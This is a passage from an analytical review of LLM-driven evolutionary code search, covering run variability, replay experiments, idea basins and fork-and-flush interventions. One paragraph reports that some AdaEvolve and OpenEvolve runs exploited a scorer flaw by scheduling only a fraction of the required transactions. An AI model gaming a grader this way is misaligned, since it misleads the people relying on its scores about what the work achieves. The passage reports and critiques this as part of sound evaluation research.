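Niki van Stein and Thomas Bäck developed LLaMEA, a system that evolves general-purpose optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function. Van Stein and colleagues have analysed LLaMEA's programs at the two levels that Kumar and colleagues used, code and behaviour.

*Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) represented each program's syntax as a graph and measured features such as its size and complexity. Programs written by different models tended to differ in these features, which suggests that each model has its own coding style. The code also tended to become more complex as a model kept revising it, and the extra complexity sometimes made the algorithm worse.

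*Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025) measured what the algorithms did as they ran, including how widely each one explored, how much it searched near good points it had already found, and how long it went without improving. It compared six versions of LLaMEA with different instructions for changing programs. Successful algorithms tended to behave similarly, searching more near good points and spending less time stuck.

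The two kinds of grouping probably have different causes. The code groups by the model that wrote it, which suggests that the shared model makes the code similar. The behaviour groups by how well the algorithm performs, which suggests that the scoring task makes the behaviour similar. Part of this second result follows from how behaviour and performance are measured, because algorithms score better by reaching low values quickly, and an algorithm that spends most of its time stuck can't do that. Two algorithms could also have the same balance between exploring and refining but use different methods.

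Programs in one run often share ancestors, so they can form clusters even when separate runs do not converge. A better test of convergence would use only the final program from each run and compare the distances between these programs with the distances between the runs' starting points.

### Why the best method depends on the number of runs

When scores vary between runs, a method's ranking can depend on how many times researchers run it. Suppose method A always scores 10, while method B scores 8 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the other. With one run each, A does better on average, 10 to 9.2. If researchers run each method five times and keep the best score, B does better, with an expected score of 12.9.

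In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real searches. They compared three search methods, all using GPT-5 mini: OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. They ran each method forty times on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. From the saved scores, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs up to forty and any number of iterations up to 200.

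The table gives the results for three of the tasks after all 200 iterations. Cloudcast involves planning cheap data transfers, and the Heilbronn problem involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Transaction scheduling involves ordering database operations so that they finish quickly. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Cloudcast (× 1,000): 1 run | 40 runs | Heilbronn (× 100): 1 run | 40 runs | Transactions: 1 run | 40 runs |
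|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 | 4,255 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 | 4,229 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 | 4,766 | 21,277 |

EvoX moves from last to first on Cloudcast because its runs vary more, and from second to first on the Heilbronn problem. The order doesn't change in circle packing, where EvoX and AdaEvolve are almost level.

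AdaEvolve's high score for transactions comes from a flaw in the scorer, which doesn't check that a program schedules all 100 transactions in each workload. AdaEvolve's best program schedules only one. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs exploited this flaw. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is lower than the averages for EvoX and OpenEvolve. AdaEvolve's lead with one run therefore probably comes from those two runs. OpenEvolve's best program also leaves out some transactions. EvoX's best program is the only one that schedules them all, and it ranks last.

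In the fifth task, PRISM, which involves assigning language models to servers, scores converged strongly. EvoX's runs averaged 26.254 and its best run scored 26.256, so none of the forty can have finished more than about 0.12 below the best. OpenEvolve's best score was also 26.256. But AdaEvolve's best run reached 26.788, and its runs averaged 26.285. If most of them stopped near 26.25, only two or three can have scored as high as the best.

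EvoX reached its best PRISM score within the first 60 of 200 iterations and did not improve after that. Its runs ended with similar scores, all below one that another method reached. A small spread in scores therefore does not show that the runs have found the best solution.

### What this means for papers that report one run

According to Oved and colleagues, papers in this field usually report one run per method and sometimes up to three. The one-run columns in the table are more reliable because they average forty runs. A single run could score well above or below a method's average, so comparing methods on one run each may favor the wrong one, even for someone who plans to run the search only once. Single runs also can't show which method would be best for someone who can run the search forty times and keep the best result.

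The forty-run columns are also limited, because each entry is the highest score from all forty runs and so depends on a single run. If only one of EvoX's forty Cloudcast runs reached 1.82, and one in forty is the true rate, a new set of forty would include at least one run that good about 64% of the time. Oved and colleagues estimate how often smaller budgets give a different ranking from the full forty runs, but they treat the forty-run ranking as correct.

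Giving every method one long run can also disadvantage methods that do better with many short runs. With a budget of about 800 proposed programs on PRISM, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations, while EvoX did best with four runs of 196.

The search method may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. In *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that simple methods matched or beat elaborate ones on mathematical bounds, agent scaffolds and machine-learning competitions. For the mathematical problems, the search space and the knowledge in the prompt mattered more than the search procedure. This fits Georgiev and colleagues' experience with expert advice. If independent attempts can reach the same score as a long lineage of programs, reaching that score does not depend on inheriting a particular series of changes.

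### The level at which runs agreed

None of these studies compares score, behaviour, strategy and code across the same set of runs. The evidence on strategy is the least systematic because researchers read some of the programs and described what they noticed, usually without counting how many runs used each method.

| Study | Score | Behaviour | Strategy | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Low agreement on the cap-set record (4 of 140 runs), higher on admissible sets | Not compared across runs | Several bin-packing rules shared one idea | No measure of overlap |
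| AlphaEvolve | Averages over repeated runs of one problem | Not compared across runs | The same three steps on Young's inequality | No measure of overlap |
| Planning heuristics | Overlapping ranges from the two starting programs | Speed and guidance measured, but not similarity between runs | FF recurred from a blind start, alongside a different method | No measure of overlap |
| Digital Red Queen | Average success against human-written warriors rose | Weak convergence | Varied examples, no count | No convergence in embeddings |
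| LLaMEA analyses | Differences between versions of the system | Successful algorithms behaved similarly | Not measured separately | Similar features within a model, different between models |
| *Evolution or Illusion?* | Close agreement for EvoX on PRISM, wide variation on some other tasks | Not compared | Not compared, apart from the scheduling trick in two AdaEvolve runs | Not compared |

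## Experiments that replay or interrupt a run

Two finished runs differ in many ways, so it is hard to trace a difference in their outcomes to any one early choice. A more direct test is to save a run partway through, change one thing in a copy, and let both the original and the copy continue, much as Lenski's group did with frozen bacteria. The experimenter can then compare the outcomes of two histories that differ in a known way, as the definition of path dependence requires.

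Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, set out what is needed to test whether part of an agent's history caused its failure. The experimenter restores a saved state, changes only the suspect part of the history that the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. The experimenter then compares the result with other continuations from the same state with the history unedited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading finished transcripts is not enough, because a reader can't tell a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it.

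Experimenters often pick runs that failed, so they need the unedited continuations for comparison. Suppose six of ten continuations succeed after the experimenter changes one action in a failed run. If five of ten also succeed when the agent repeats its original action, the original failure was mostly bad luck, and the change appears to raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls this control a "paired placebo" and subtracts its success rate from that of the edited continuations.

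Restoring a state exactly can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random. Continuations from the restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which calls fail, and restoring that position removed every difference. Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted language model, in which case the experimenter has to compare many continuations of each version.

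### Replaying a breakthrough

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of evolutionary code search in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five models and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical and ten came from contests on the programming site AtCoder. Each run lasted 100 iterations. The dataset includes the prompts that produced the programs, so a companion package, EvoReplay, can send the same prompt to a model again.

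They did this ten times for each of 36 breakthroughs, meaning programs that set a new best score in their run. Two of the four published examples are labeled "neutral" and "regress", so the selection may have been looser. The replays nearly always produced a program that ran, but almost never the original program. For the median breakthrough, the replays recovered 76% of the original score.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. But the 0.76 compares the replay's score with the whole original score, not with the improvement over the parent program that the model was revising. A better measure of the recovered gain would be

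(replay score − parent score) / (original score − parent score)

If the original scored 1.00 and the replay 0.76, the replay recovered 52% of the gain over a parent that scored 0.50, but did worse than a parent that scored 0.90. In one published example, replays labelled "parent-revert" reached 0.96 of the original score. Judging by the label, the model mostly went back to something like the parent, which already scored nearly as well as the original.

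Scores should also drop somewhat on replay, because the experimenters chose programs that had done unusually well. The best of the ten replays would be more informative than the typical one, because a search keeps its best attempts. If one replay in ten matched the original, a run that missed the breakthrough the first time would probably reach it within a few dozen more attempts at the same prompt.

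The experiment therefore shows that a single step usually has many possible outcomes, some of which may be about as good as the one that happened. It does not show how likely a run was to reach that step, because all ten replays start from the same saved prompt, which already contains the parent program and other material from the run.

The replays also don't show what would have happened next, because each stops after one new program. In the citrate experiment, the bacteria continued to evolve after Blount and others revived them. Two programs with equal scores could lead to very different outcomes or to the same one. To find out, researchers would have to continue the search from each replayed program. Running 50 further iterations for each of the 360 replays would take 18,000 iterations, compared with about 12,100 in the whole dataset. Doing the same for four breakthroughs with ten replays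 each would take 2,000.

### Deleted code and short lineages

In EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues also measured how often the model added back lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In the median run, these made up about 30% of added lines. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of returning lines rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs.

In one run, the model was adjusting the cooling rate of a simulated annealing program, which controls how quickly the program stops accepting worse solutions. It replaced 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old value four iterations later, then deleted and restored it once more. This resembles the two-step cycles that Gurkan and colleagues found without selection, although here every program received a score.

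The main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the 30% figure also counts lines that differ in their numbers, comments or spacing. Some of the increase over time would happen anyway, because a lineage that has deleted more lines has more for a new line to match. Comparing each run's added lines with those deleted by an unrelated run on the same task would show how many matches are just common code.

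The format of the model's answers also affected the result. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits to the existing program, 20% of code changes were lines that returned with only their numbers changed. The share was 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time.

The returning lines are evidence that small accidents are often reversible. A run that deletes a useful constant may well get it back a few iterations later. A choice between two algorithms might be harder to reverse, since many lines would have to change together, but counting individual lines cannot test that possibility.

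The chain of parents behind each run's best program was short, with a median depth of 4 in the programming contests and 6 in mathematics. Most of the 100 iterations therefore went into other branches. A chain this short cannot contain a long series of small chance changes, but a single lucky step could account for much of the result. Other branches may still have influenced the best program, because some of these systems also show programs other than the parent to the model.

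Runs with similar gains in score can also produce programs that perform very differently on new tests. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from the contest problems on AtCoder's private tests, which the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's programs had both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's was rated 1,606 points above the starting program and ShinkaEvolve's 1,610 points below it. The comparison involves one run of each system, so the difference may not be typical of either.

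### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit in EvoTrace, but other types were more likely to help. Adding or removing an external library raised the odds of a better score by a factor of 3.6, and replacing a core part of the algorithm raised them by a factor of 1.55.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a run's progress could come from tuning numerical constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a model pick out up to eight constants in each, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts. Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method, then tried 24 combinations of values while the rest of the program stayed fixed. It chose the first eight combinations at random and each later one based on the results so far.

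Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, the tuned score was also compared with the best score from the original run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In the most extreme case, a version of the Heilbronn point-placing problem, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned mid-run program reached 0.886.

The later iterations of these runs were therefore unnecessary for reaching the final score, though they may have found better designs. The experiment compared a tuned mid-run program with an untuned final one, and the final program might also have improved with tuning. Tuning both with the same budget would show which design is better.

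The same method could help compare separate runs. Suppose two runs end with programs that score 0.52 and 0.88, and tuning their constants raises both to 0.89. The original gap would then have come from the choice of constants, not from a better strategy. If the gap remained after tuning, a difference in the algorithms would be a more likely explanation.

### Idea basins

Cai and colleagues studied longer runs, in which a coding agent works on one problem for hours or days. The agent edits files, tests its program and can submit it for a score any number of times. The eight runs on the contest problem p171, whose final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0 as mentioned earlier, each had a budget of about $100 and took around 80 hours.

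To see whether the runs had also settled on different approaches, the researchers made a map of the submitted programs:

1. A language model rewrote each program as a detailed specification, leaving out variable names, comments and layout. This keeps two programs from looking alike just because one agent wrote both.
2. The model compared the specifications in groups of three and ranked the pairs by how similar their methods were.
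3. An algorithm placed every program on a flat map so that the distances fit these rankings as well as possible. If the model judged A to be more like B than like C, A should be closer to B.

The researchers drew the maps from 80% of the judgements and tested them on the rest. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the held-out judgements on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that two dimensions capture much of the model's similarity judgements. It doesn't show that those judgements are right, and the same model wrote the specifications and judged them.

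On the map for p171, each run's submissions mostly stayed in one area, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. They identify five basins for the eight runs. In another contest problem, AHC014, the two highest-scoring runs were in one basin and the other six were in a second. If basins were unrelated to scores, the two runs that shared a basin would have a 1-in-28 chance of being the top two, although AHC014 is the clearest example among the mapped tasks.

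The boundaries of the basins are less certain than the shaded maps make them look. Cai and colleagues drew them with k-means, which divides points into however many groups the user requests, even if the points are spread evenly. A second way of drawing the maps gave a similar pattern with less distinct boundaries. On a job-scheduling task, two basins overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, so the researchers draw no conclusions about basins there.

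A test that avoids this problem would measure whether a run's late submissions are closer to its own early ones than to those of other runs. It would require no clusters and would also show drift, which step sizes alone can miss. On a task of packing shapes into a rectangle, no run took a step between submissions larger than 4.4 times the typical one after the first quarter of its budget, but many small steps in one direction can still cover a long distance.

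How much runs differ may also depend on task difficulty. Cai and colleagues had three open models solve logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. They scored each run from 0, for random guessing, to 1, for matching a strong conventional solver. Runs varied most when the average score was about 0.5, and very little when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard for the models. Agreement between runs on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on a harder one.

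They interpret this pattern as a sign that runs explore distinct basins. But any score limited to the range from 0 to 1 can vary less when its mean is near either end. If the mean is a, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.5 when a = 0.5 and 0.3 when a = 0.9. Some of the peak in the middle would therefore appear even if the runs did not explore distinct basins.

### How early agents settle on an approach

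Robeyns and colleagues had the impression that their coding agent's later ideas were often variations on its first ones. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured this tendency and compared it with human behaviour. They used ten competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine-learning models. Agents had eight hours and at most ten completed attempts per run. GPT-5 rated each attempt from 0 to 4 for how much it departed from earlier attempts in the same run, and its ratings correlated well with those of human annotators (0.73).

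Novelty fell over time for both people and agents, but faster for agents. The researchers also sorted the reasoning of one agent, AIDE running on the open model Qwen3-32B, into types. The share spent on fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early in a run to about 25% by the end, while the share spent on adjusting the current approach rose from about 15% to more than half.

Some decline in the measure is expected, because each new attempt has more earlier attempts to differ from. This also applies to people, so it cannot by itself explain why the agents declined faster. The human competitors submitted over most of a competition's duration and may have picked up ideas from other people's public code, whereas the agents worked alone for a few hours. Giving an agent the same public code partway through a run would show how much of the difference comes from access to that code.

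Agents that settled early could still settle on an unconventional approach. Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' solutions with hundreds or thousands of public human solutions for each competition. GPT-5's solutions were rated about twice as novel as those of gold medallists, but only 21% of its runs performed well enough for any medal. In one run on classifying diseased cassava leaves, the agent found a highly unusual method by its fourth attempt and refined it through its tenth, with the same accuracy for six attempts in a row.

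This is evidence of narrowing within runs, and it fits with the idea basins. It doesn't show whether separate runs settle on the same approach. Bhushan and colleagues have eight runs for most combinations of agent and competition, so comparing the runs' final methods would help answer this.

### Copying the files and clearing the conversation

Cai and colleagues then interrupted runs. Their agent's history is stored in the workspace, which contains the files it has written, and in the conversation, which contains its earlier reasoning and results. The intervention, called fork-and-flush, copies the workspace and clears the conversation.

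A run starts with four agents in empty workspaces. Each gets about 6% of the total budget, and the one with the best score continues alone. When the run has used 33% of its budget, the system makes four copies of that agent's workspace and starts a new agent in each, with no memory of the conversation. Each branch gets about 6% of the budget, then the system keeps the best one and discards the others. The same thing happens at 66%.

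Together, the branches use about 72% of the budget. The winning lineage receives only about 46% from its first file to its last, so it must reach its result with less than half the continuous work of an ordinary run.

In the later two rounds, two of the four new agents were also told to choose a different approach. An agent with this instruction scored best in 81 of 178 rounds (46%), close to the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference. The instruction may still have changed what the agents tried, since this figure reflects only which branch scored best.

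The comparison covered 13 tasks, with the same budget for every method. Because the tasks had different scales, Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. A single long run averaged 0.47, the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54, and fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, with the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks. Fork-and-flush's gain over single runs was 0.31, which is easier to interpret than the 66% they report, because the percentage depends on treating the worst run as zero.

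The intervention also brought the scores of separate runs closer together. On p171, the standard deviation fell from 13.3 for single runs to 3.4, while the mean rose from 84.3 to 92.8. Much of the gap between runs could therefore be avoided without changing the model, task or starting point. The smaller spread does not show that the runs ended with the same method, because choosing the best of several branches reduces variation on most tasks.

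### History in the conversation and in the files

On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested each half of the intervention alone. One version cleared the conversation but had only one branch. The other made four branches, each with the full conversation. The table shows the average over all 11 tasks and the results for five of them.

| Task | Single run | Clear the conversation | Four branches | Both |
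|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of 11 tasks (rescaled) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Shape packing | 88.6 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Contest problem p150 | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Contest problem p171 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| Finding the best order for 1,000 items | 24.6 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Code-breaking | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

Branching with the full conversation beat a single run on 10 of the 11 tasks. The branches had the same files and conversation, so they could differ only through chance after the split. Some continuations from the same state were better than others, and an ordinary run gets only one. The success of branching therefore means that a run's history had not fully determined where it would end.

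Clearing the conversation gave less consistent results. It raised the average score by 0.10, but scores improved on only 6 of the 11 tasks and fell on the other 5. It did better than any other version on p150 and worse than leaving the run alone on p171. If old conversations were the main reason runs stalled, clearing them should have helped on almost every task. They seem to hold a run back on some tasks and contain useful information on others.

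Clearing was more reliable when combined with branching. Doing both beat branching alone on 9 of the 11 tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. A plausible reason is that a fresh agent may either find a better approach or waste time rediscovering what the last one knew. With four branches, the run can discard the failures instead of having to accept a single agent's result.

The files can also keep a run in place. In one shape-packing run, Cai and colleagues followed four fresh agents that started from the same workspace without the old conversation. Three stayed within one typical step of where they began, apparently taking up the existing program and continuing to refine it. The fourth moved 43 steps away in its first submission and led the run to a new basin. On the second type of map, it moved about 10 steps, still more than twice the largest move by any single run.

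That example doesn't show that clearing the conversation caused the jump. The same map would need to include branches that kept their conversations, so that the researchers could count how many of those also jumped. To measure what the files contribute, they would also need a version that keeps the conversation but removes the files. Without that version, the ablation can measure only what the conversation adds once the files are in place.

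ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software, provides evidence that files alone can carry mistakes forward. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite its finding that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier fixes.

The code-breaking task was the exception among the 13. The agent had to recover the secrets behind as many of 200 encrypted problems as possible. A single long run recovered 155 on average, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush and 141 for the best of four short runs. Versions that gave the winning lineage less continuous work tended to do worse, and clearing the conversation alone lowered the total by about seven. One long, uninterrupted investigation may have been more useful here than several fresh starts. The best way to split a budget also varied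 in the repeated runs of OpenEvolve and EvoX.

*AgentGA* compares three setups on 16 Kaggle competitions. A single agent in one long conversation beat 61.2% of human teams on average. A series of fresh agents that inherited nothing beat 65.8%, and fresh agents that inherited earlier workspaces beat 71.1%. This order is consistent with old files helping more than old conversations, but the gain from inheriting workspaces is uncertain (95% interval −0.8 to 12.3 points).

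Another, simpler explanation for the long conversation's poor result is that the single agent stopped early. It could run 180 experiments, but in 14 of the 16 competitions it stopped well short, after a median of 22.5. Fresh agents may have done better largely because the system kept starting new ones. Early stopping is less likely to explain the results of Cai and colleagues, whose system told the agent to continue whenever it stopped and gave every method the same budget.

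*AgentGA* also provides a small test of whether an early lead lasts. The system maintains three parallel lineages, and it ran for at least ten rounds in 14 competitions. The lineage leading at the midpoint finished best in only 6 of those competitions, compared with about 4.7 expected by chance. Lineages that had fallen behind could catch up by borrowing from the others.
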